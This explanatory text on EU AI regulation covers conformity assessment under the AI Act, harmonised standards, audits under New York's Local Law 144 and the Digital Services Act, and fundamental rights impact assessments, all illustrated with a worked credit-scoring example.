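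The certificate also expires after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, and the notified body can renew it only after a reassessment. Internal control produces no certificate, so a self-assessment has no expiry date. The software company could assess its scoring system in 2028 and still rely on that assessment in 2038, as long as it had made no substantial modification. It would have to monitor the system and update its risk file in the meantime, but it would not have to repeat the whole assessment by any fixed date.

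### What the public can see

The main product of this work is the technical documentation, which under Annex IV of the Act must describe the system's purpose, design, data, testing, performance, risk management and oversight measures. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide and notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms.

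Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, a short document that states, on the provider's sole responsibility, that the system complies and lists any harmonised standards used. The provider then affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in the EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market.

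| Document | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Database entry, including the system's purpose and a short description of how it works | The public |
| Declaration of conformity | The public, as a copy in the database |
| Instructions for use | The deployer, and the public through the database |
| Certificate from a notified body, if there is one | The public, as a copy in the database |
| Technical documentation, including the risk file and test results | The provider, a notified body if one is involved, and authorities on request |
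| Documents on the quality management system | The provider, a notified body if one is involved, and authorities on request |

Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section of the database. Providers register systems for critical infrastructure nationally.

A woman from group B whose application the bank has refused could therefore find a signed statement that the scoring system complies with the law and read in the instructions that it is 86.4% accurate. She would probably not learn that it wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy people in her group, because the instructions may leave that figure to the technical documentation.

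There are reasons to keep some of this material confidential, since full documentation could help fraudsters game a credit score and competitors copy the model. But the company could publish a table of error rates by group without revealing how the model works.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A system that has passed its assessment must be reassessed after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. The rule applies even if the provider sells no further copies and only the existing deployer keeps using the system.

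A system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. The software company could write in 2028 that it will retrain its model every three months on recent loans, using the same kinds of data, and will release a new version only if wrongful refusals have not risen in either group. It could then retrain on those terms without a new assessment, but it would need one if it later added applicants' rent payments to the data and this altered the error rates enough to affect compliance.

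Without this exception, the company would have to repeat the assessment four times a year, and might prefer to leave an outdated model in place. But the company writes the plan, and a vague one that allows "regular updates to maintain performance" might cover almost anything. Annex VII requires the notified body that issued the certificate to assess changes that could affect compliance. Under internal control, the company itself decides whether a change is substantial, and an authority might not examine that decision for years, if at all.

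A system can also get worse without changing. Suppose a recession puts many people into short-term jobs, and the model, trained on data from more stable times, begins to refuse 1,500 creditworthy people in every 10,000 applications. Nobody has substantially modified the software, so Article 43 does not require a new assessment. The provider must still manage risks and monitor the system, but the declaration of conformity from 2028 stays in the database.

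### Use before the assessment is complete

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority authorise a particular high-risk system in its own country before the conformity assessment is finished. The authority can do this only for exceptional reasons concerning public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation is temporary, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay.

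During a flood, for example, an emergency service might want software that ranks incoming calls by urgency. The authority could allow the software only if it concluded that the system met the Act's requirements, so it would have to do a quick check. It must also inform the Commission and the other Member States. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. The bank could hardly use this route, since wanting faster loan decisions is not an emergency.

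In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after the use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. This protects data, but it comes too late for someone officers have already arrested because of a false match.

Products have no access to Article 46. Their manufacturers can use only the exceptions in the law on the product concerned.

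### How standards create a presumption of compliance

The Act's requirements are broad. A provider that has to achieve "appropriate" accuracy needs to know how to measure it and what to write down. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail, as they have for other products since 1985.

The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, private European standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. Its experts write a draft, and anyone with an interest can comment. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

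The standard has legal effect only after that publication. A system that follows it is then presumed to comply, but only with the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission specified in its request. Standards remain voluntary, so a provider can show compliance another way, but it then has to persuade the authority that its method was good enough.

This system depends on the standards, which were not ready on time. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

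One standard, EN 18286, has since been completed. It sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and announced its publication at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Some accounts give October as the publication date because the presumption of conformity began then. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the presumption to 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A week later, the Parliament's researchers described the other standards as still in development.

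EN 18286 helps the software company with the first of its three checks under Annex VI. It creates no presumption that the credit score is accurate or fair, since a company can follow excellent procedures and still produce a model that works badly for group B. It also doesn't let biometrics providers assess themselves, because Article 43 requires standards on the system itself for that, covering matters such as data, oversight and accuracy. Unless such standards or common specifications are available before December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

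The Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that many companies already use to manage AI. That could have been faster, but the Commission rejected the standard because its concept of risk and overall aim differed too much from the Act's. The decision was probably right, but it meant that new standards had to be written. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write common specifications either, although it said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

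Some of the remaining drafts may have trouble passing the Commission's review. Under its checklist, standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should include tests that other people can reproduce. The draft on risk management seems to leave such room, because it lets each provider set its own limit for acceptable risk.

### Private committees and decisions about rights

Letting engineers agree on the strength of a lift cable is fairly uncontroversial, but a standard on bias or human oversight involves other questions, such as which groups a provider should compare and how much inequality it may leave. When she opened an inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman noted that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights, as well as technical ones (*Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU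 standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the committee, and that citizens cannot check this because the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings are not public. It wanted the Commission to apply to the committee the transparency and balance rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The complaint has a legal basis in the EU Court of Justice's holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, observed that the Court had not decided whether this interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

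The Commission gave several answers:

- Standards require technical knowledge, much of which is in industry, and companies are their main users.
- In a questionnaire of March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts.
- Organisations for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment take part, with EU funding. The one for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.
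- Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard. Parliament and the Member States can object to one even after it has been cited.

The questionnaire figure is the most direct reply to the charge of dominance, but it is weaker than it looks. It groups independent experts with civil society, although the complaint was partly about consultants who do not disclose their clients. The Commission could not verify the answers because it holds no official statistics and the membership list does not show affiliations. A head count also does not measure influence. The environmental organisation, for example, seems to follow the work without actively participating in technical discussions. According to the Commission, such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process. A company that can pay several employees to attend meetings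 for three years has an advantage that a small grant does not remove.

Companies do not appear to be writing the rules alone. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups and says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. In October the Commission had separately proposed changes to the whole standards system. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), these would make the process faster and give smaller companies more say.

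The decision clears the Commission of breaking its duties, but the critics' main objection is that a private body makes choices that a parliament should make. Judging by the drafts so far, the committee is more likely to avoid the hardest choices and leave them to providers. If it doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, the software company will decide the limit in a file that outsiders cannot see, whereas people could at least read and challenge a limit set by the committee.

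### Why the Commission preferred self-assessment

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it said most providers of Annex III systems should assess themselves because the sector was changing quickly, the law was at an early stage, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. Existing certifiers knew about product safety, but hiring tools and credit scores posed different kinds of risk. The Commission thought internal checks could work if authorities enforced the rules strictly afterwards. A recital in the final Act repeats part of this reasoning and limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

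The argument that outside certifiers lack expertise was reasonable in 2021, but it gets weaker every year because certifiers will learn to assess credit scores only if they are asked to. It also applies to providers. If professional certifiers do not know how to assess discrimination, a software company with thirty employees may not know either, and it has a financial interest in a favorable result.

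The Commission's argument also depends on strict enforcement afterwards, and self-assessment is hard to defend without it. An authority that reviewed one file in twenty might give companies a good reason to be careful, but if it reviewed only the files of systems that had already caused a scandal, a company could reasonably expect never to be checked.

### Breast implants and the medical device backlog

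Critics of self-assessment usually want outside assessors instead. Europe has long used them for medical devices, with mixed results.

In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The patient who brought the case argued that checking invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

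The Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. EU device law has since made unannounced audits compulsory.

PIP is a poor argument for self-assessment, because a company that deceived its assessor would also have signed a false declaration if it had assessed itself. But the case does show that an outside certificate gives little assurance if the assessor mainly reviews procedures and documents. If the software company had left self-employed applicants out of its test data, for example, a notified body that read only the test report might see nothing wrong. Annex VII improves on the old device rules by giving assessors access to the data and requiring them to run tests when the provider's tests do not satisfy them.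 However, that requirement depends on the judgment of an assessor whom the provider chooses and pays. Annex VII also requires periodic audits, but none of them has to be unannounced.

The other difficulty is the capacity of the outside bodies. Stricter rules for medical devices began to apply in May 2021, and manufacturers needed new certificates from notified bodies that had themselves been designated under stricter requirements. By October 2022 these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. Almost 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. The EU feared that hospitals would run out of safe and necessary devices, so in 2023 it extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

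A similar queue for AI systems would also do harm. The bank's loan officers wrongly refused more people than the system does, so if an outside assessment delayed the system by a year, the bank would wrongly refuse 1,300 more people in that year, leaving aside any later review. If the assessor noticed the results for group B and the company halved that group's wrongful refusals before the sale, the bank would wrongly refuse 750 fewer people a year. That would make up for the delay's harm in less than two years, and sooner if other banks bought the same system. If the assessor found nothing, the delay would have caused the extra refusals without preventing any.

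Much therefore depends on whether the assessors are competent and available. In July 2026, the EU gave missing arrangements for outside assessment as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. NANDO, the Commission's public database, lists the bodies that Member States have designated. Existing product assessors have until January 2028 to apply, about six months before the duties for products begin, which leaves little time if many apply late. Those that meet the conditions can at least start work under their existing designation.

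Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend all or part of the outside procedure to the other uses in Annex III that providers now assess themselves, such as credit scoring. It would have to consider the capacity of notified bodies and how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks. A gradual extension, starting with systems that one provider sells to many deployers, would avoid some of the trouble with medical devices. But most of the evidence on internal control will be in technical files that only the providers have read. Unless national authorities inspect a fair number of those files, including those of companies that nobody has complained about, the Commission will have little basis for deciding either way.

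## What independent audits of algorithms can establish

The AI Act contains no general duty to commission an independent audit of a high-risk system. It provides for outside checks only in particular cases. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems and products, national authorities can inspect a system, and outside evaluators examine some general-purpose models. Any other audit is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

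Two other laws do require independent audits. New York City's Local Law 144 has covered software for hiring and promotion since July 2023, and Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Neither applies to the bank's loans, but both have already led to published audits, while the AI Act's high-risk rules have no track record yet.

### How an audit differs from a conformity assessment

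An audit checks an organisation or system against stated criteria. It is independent if the auditor has no stake in the result. To judge what an audit is worth, we need to know who commissioned it, which criteria and what access the auditor had, and who sees the result.

The Act settles most of these questions for a conformity assessment. The provider starts the procedure, the criteria are the requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider can sell the system if the assessment is successful. In a voluntary audit, the client and the auditor can agree on everything by contract. The bank could commission an independent audit of only the score's average accuracy and keep the report to itself. A consumer group could also carry out an independent audit, testing the same score for ethnic bias and publishing everything it found, but the bank would not have to give it any data.

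What the auditor examines also matters. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish checks on data, models, processes and the final product. In the lending example, the main choice is whether to audit the software company's process, the model, or the outcomes at the bank.

| Subject of the audit | A finding it could reach | A finding it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Process: procedures, records and responsibilities | Nobody compared error rates by group before the sale | Whether the score treats group B worse |
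| Model: behaviour on test data | The system refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in group B and 10% in group A | Whether the bank's loan officers correct these errors |
| Outcomes: decisions about real applicants | Loan officers mostly reverse refusals in group A, so the relative gap widens | Why the model makes the errors in the first place |

An audit of outcomes measures harm most directly, but it can only begin once the system is affecting people. The outcome data may also be incomplete. A bank, for instance, rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A process audit can take place before the system is sold, but a company may have excellent procedures and a poor model. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, had official approval but proved biased in live use.

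*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) combines separate criteria for governance, risk assessment and differences between groups in one audit for Local Law 144. The law requires only the comparison of groups.

### What access allows an auditor to find

An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that the software company set a limit of 6% and recorded a result of 5.64%, but has to trust the figures, which can be wrong. Under the Digital Services Act, the online retailer Zalando had to publish content moderation statistics. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that Zalando's auditor applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers. The auditor could not have discovered this from the published report alone.

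An auditor with "black-box" access can submit inputs to a system and see the outputs, but not how the system produces them. For example, an auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode to a credit-scoring system and count how many pairs receive different scores, without the company having to reveal its code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access.

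In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access. Access to a model's inner workings lets them search for failures more efficiently, and training data and internal test results help them decide where to look. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum level of access may not be enough for a rigorous audit.

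How much access an auditor needs depends on the system. A large language model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them, which makes internal access especially valuable. A credit-scoring model with a dozen inputs is much easier to test from outside. Its auditor would probably learn more from the training data and the bank's repayment records than from the model's parameters, because tests with invented applications cannot show whether real people in a particular group repay their loans.

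Even generous access may not be enough if a company keeps poor records. Zornetta reports that LinkedIn's auditor could not reach a conclusion on the company's moderation statistics, because LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the processes and systems that produced them. An auditor's access to a company also may not extend to its software vendor. New York employers usually lease their hiring tools, so neither they nor the auditors they hire can normally inspect the vendor's model and training data. An auditor hired by the bank might have the same difficulty with the software company.

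### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 applies to tools that replace or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency responsible for the law, told a City Council committee that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of these:

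Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible adverse effect on the group. It is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination.

Using the credit score, the bank approves 76% of group A and 65% of group B, so the formula gives a ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.76 = 0.86 for group B. The system passes the four-fifths rule, although it refuses creditworthy people in group B twice as often as those in group A. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because the formula uses only approval rates and no data on who would have repaid.

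For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and nearly all of them are men, the audit misses the disparity in who gets interviewed. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells such audits, so their criticism did not come from a general hostility to auditing.

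*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that Local Law 144 imposes no obligations when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published ratio would be useful evidence for anyone who sued.

### How many employers published an audit

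For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit. Some may not have used such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is illegal or unnecessary, which the study calls "null compliance". The AI Act has a similar gap, because a provider that considers its system outside Annex III does not have to register anything.

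Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, would fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day and a discrimination case could cost far more. Such withholding is a plausible explanation for the favourable published results, though the interviews do not prove it.

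In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in this group.

More worryingly, they found that in 83% of the audits the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and that the auditors left these people out of the ratios. Suppose the bank's test included another 200 applicants of unknown group, about 2% of the total. If all of them belonged to group B and the system refused them all, the approval rate for group B would fall from 65% to 59%, and its impact ratio would fall from 0.86 to 0.78, below the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths rule.

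Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits. If all the missing applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was still 28%.

Some audits were unlikely to reveal anything about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when employers have too little data from real applicants, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another auditor marked tools as having "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

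The city did little to catch such problems. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller judged the first two years of enforcement ineffective in a December 2025 review. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency.

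The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. Better enforcement should produce more audits and more accurate ones, but it would not require any employer to stop using a biased tool.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act is more demanding. At least once a year, platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor to check whether they meet their obligations, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content.

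Zornetta describes several safeguards. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, take a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must provide the access the auditor needs. The audit opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. According to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, if the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

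Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). In the 2024 round, auditors found that only Wikipedia complied with every applicable obligation, while Booking.com complied with 33 out of 80. In the 2025 round, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received a negative overall opinion, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026).

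A few failures can lead to a negative overall opinion. For individual obligations, Gjorgjiev and colleagues report that the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the rounds, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. That could mean that audits lead platforms to correct their faults. But the three authors work for KPMG, and four services were new to the second round. The shares for the three types of opinion also add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor gives no opinion where it previously gave a negative one, the figures improve even if the platform has not.

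In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next round. Albert reports that BDO gave no opinion on obligations that the European Commission was investigating. BDO was following the guidance of an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. That is a reason for caution, but it means that auditors give no opinion on the obligations where someone already suspects a violation.

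When auditors did give an opinion on systemic risks, they mostly checked that the platform had a documented procedure and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. The Digital Services Act gives platforms a lot of freedom to decide what counts as an adequate assessment, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some audit reports used the platforms' own benchmarks. An auditor of the software company would face the same problem, because the company sets its own limit for acceptable risk.

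Auditors do better with precise duties. For example, platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found negative opinions on this duty in 43% of the second-round reports.

### What followed the audits

A Commission official told Bertuzzi (2024) that auditors had worked diligently in the first round, that the round was largely a success, and that many companies were already correcting themselves. The Commission has also imposed penalties, though it is hard to tell how much the audits contributed. KPMG links the Commission's first 15 investigations to platforms' answers to its requests for information. By early 2026, two of the investigations had ended in binding commitments and one in a €120 million fine for X.

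An audit and an investigation of the same company can produce very different results, as they did for the marketplace AliExpress. Its first auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company €550 million for failing to deal adequately with unsafe and counterfeit goods, as Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. According to Ernicke's *Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that AliExpress had underestimated the problem by relying on a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. An auditor with proper access could presumably have noticed that. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

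The third round of Digital Services Act reports was still incomplete at the start of December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that FTI Consulting had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across the site, arguing that it would push people to less safe alternatives and endanger adult users' privacy. FTI rejected this argument, but only the Commission or a court can force the company to change.

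ChatGPT will soon be subject to these audits. The Commission added it to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. It must meet the extra duties by the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Its auditor will check it against the Digital Services Act, not against the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

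### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look trustworthy without testing it properly. They object that the client chooses and pays the auditor, that the criteria are vague, and that nothing happens when a system fails.

The objection about payment is partly right. FTI criticised both X and Pornhub while they were paying for its work, so a paid auditor can still be frank. But X then switched to another auditor, and other firms will have noticed. Article 37 prevents a platform from paying more for a good result, but the platform can still hire a firm that is more cautious about criticising it.

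Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer a mathematical model of why paperwork and harm can coexist. In their model, a company that sells AI produces just enough evidence of responsibility to satisfy buyers. It then reduces harm only as far as the risk of a penalty makes worthwhile. Up to the point where no harm remains, its effort is roughly:

Effort to reduce harm = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure without audits + exposure through independent audits)

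"Exposure" measures how readily evidence of harm can lead to enforcement. In the worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the company does nothing. It is 37% when the buyer finds it hard to switch suppliers and there are no independent audit rights, 27% when switching is easier, and zero when switching is easier and audit rights are strong.

The percentages follow from assumed values and do not estimate any real market. But the formula does show that independent audits achieve nothing when the penalty is zero, because the penalty multiplies everything else. This fits Local Law 144 fairly well, since the law attaches no penalty to a bad result. Similarly, an audit of the bank's credit score would do little for group B unless someone could act on the findings.

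### Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

One proposal is to accredit auditors, so that a public body checks their competence and can withdraw their permission to practise. This might have stopped auditors from passing off random numbers as test data, but there is little evidence that accreditation would be enough. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated and still missed the breast implant fraud at PIP, and the accounting firms that audit platforms are already experienced professionals.

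A regulator could also choose the auditor and control the access, so that a company cannot replace a critical auditor or negotiate over what the auditor sees. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits. *Null Compliance* cites several studies that found false data in environmental monitoring. One of them, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* by Duflo and colleagues (2013), describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent others to repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully than those the factories chose and paid as usual, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

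That is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen and paid. It applies only partly to algorithms, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no such limit for wrongful loan refusals. Still, the Comptroller's review found far more potential problems in the same 32 documents, which suggests that repeat checks are worthwhile for algorithm audits too.

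Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to submit every audit to a central public archive, in a standard format and with the tool's version number. They had seen employers overwrite old reports with new ones at the same web address. An archive would make it harder to remove an embarrassing audit, although an employer that denied being covered by the law could still submit nothing. Outsiders noticed from audits published under the Digital Services Act that X had changed auditors and that auditors were withholding opinions, but publication did not make X accept FTI's recommendations.

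Pass marks would attach consequences to bad results, but a badly chosen pass mark could do harm. Under the four-fifths rule, the bank's credit score would pass with a ratio of 0.86, and the bank could advertise that it had passed an independent fairness audit. The same system would fail if a regulator required that no group's rate of wrongful refusal be more than 1.25 times another's, because the rate for group B is twice that for group A. To apply that limit, the auditor would need a reliable estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid, and rules for handling applicants whose group is unknown. Without such rules, a company close to the limit could choose the data and assumptions that let it pass.

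Neither law sets a pass mark for bias, so we cannot learn from their results whether a pass mark would reduce discrimination. A regulator could find out by introducing such a mark for a single use, such as consumer credit, and repeating a random sample of the audits itself.

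## Assessing effects on fundamental rights before first use

The software company cannot fully assess how its scoring system will affect this bank's applicants, so Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers to carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as equal treatment, data protection and access to an effective remedy.

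### Who must carry out an assessment

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* covers three kinds of deployer:

- public bodies that use a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure
- private organisations that provide public services, such as schools, clinics and housing providers, when they use the same systems
- anyone who uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance

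The bank has to carry out an assessment because it scores loan applicants. Most private employers do not have to. A town council that uses software to rank 40 applicants for a clerk's job must assess the effects on their rights, but a supermarket chain that ranks 40,000 applicants with the same software need not. Article 27 also leaves out systems that are high-risk only because of the product they belong to, even when a public hospital uses them.

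Parliament wanted a much wider duty that covered all deployers of Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure, but the Commission and the member states' governments pressed for the narrower one (Mantelero, 2024, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*). Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, connects the focus on public bodies with the state's primary responsibility for human rights. That is a good reason to include the town council, but it doesn't explain why the supermarket's applicants need less protection, since employers can discriminate too.

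### A draft for the bank

The assessment has six elements. The bank might fill them in like this:

| Element | The bank's draft |
|---|---|
| Processes in which it will use the system | The system scores every loan application. Loan officers review refusals and can reverse them. |
| Period and frequency of use | Daily from September 2028, for about 50,000 applications a year. |
| People and groups affected | All applicants, especially members of group B, seasonal workers and people with short credit histories. |
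| Specific risks of harm | About 4,700 wrongful refusals a year before review, possibly more often in some groups. Some of these people will borrow elsewhere on worse terms. |
| Human oversight | Trained officers compare refusals with the original documents. The bank counts their reversals by group. |
| Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | A refused applicant can ask for a new decision from an officer who has not seen the score. A named manager can suspend the system. |

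The risks of harm are the hardest element to assess, because the bank depends on what the software company tells it. If the instructions give only overall figures, the bank can't know that group B, with 19% of the creditworthy applicants, would receive 1,500 of the 4,700 wrongful refusals (32%). Mantelero complains that the Act regulates this flow of information vaguely and should have included a clear duty of disclosure. The bank could make disclosure a condition of the purchase, though a small bank may not have the bargaining power.

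The last element is ambiguous. On a natural reading, the bank only has to plan what it will do once something has gone wrong. Mantelero argues that a risk "materialises" as soon as a deployer designs a particular use, before anyone suffers harm, so the bank must also take preventive measures. Otherwise, he points out, a law about managing risks would require remedies but no prevention. His reading would protect applicants better, but the drafting history counts against it, because Parliament's version expressly required a detailed plan for reducing the harms and the final text omits this requirement.

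Article 27 also does not specify what the bank must do if the assessment finds a high risk to rights. Mantelero infers from the Charter that a deployer may not accept such a risk unless a competing interest justifies restricting those rights. But Article 27 contains no such test. The bank could write that group B will fare worse, describe its complaints procedure and start using the system without breaching Article 27. Anti-discrimination law might still forbid that use.

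### What filing does

Once the bank has finished the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment or reply, and Article 27 sets no waiting period, so the bank could start scoring applicants the same day.

The bank does not have to publish the assessment either. Public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, but a private bank need not. A refused applicant from group B would therefore have no right under Article 27 to read what the bank had predicted about her group.

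Filing still has some value. If the bank had reported a risk to group B and then done nothing, the authority would have written evidence that the bank knew. Mantelero thinks notification may make deployers take the task more seriously than data protection assessments, which regulators usually see only if they ask for them or a case goes to court. That is plausible if deployers expect someone to read the form.

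The duty is weaker after the first use. The bank must update the information if it "considers" that one of the elements has changed, so it largely decides for itself when to look again. In similar cases it may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Fifty banks could then submit much the same text from the software company, although the purpose of Article 27 is to examine each bank's circumstances. The requirement that cases be similar should prevent the worst instances, but the article does not define similarity.

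The Act also sets no specific fine for breaching Article 27. It leaves penalties to the Member States, and Mantelero fears that some will exempt public bodies, as Spain did under the GDPR.

### Prior consultation under the GDPR

Article 36 of the GDPR is stricter. It requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains after the data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires when the organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights.

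| | Article 27 of the AI Act | Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| When must the deployer contact the authority? | After every assessment, unless an exemption applies | When a high risk remains |
| What must it do? | Submit the results | Consult the authority before processing the data |
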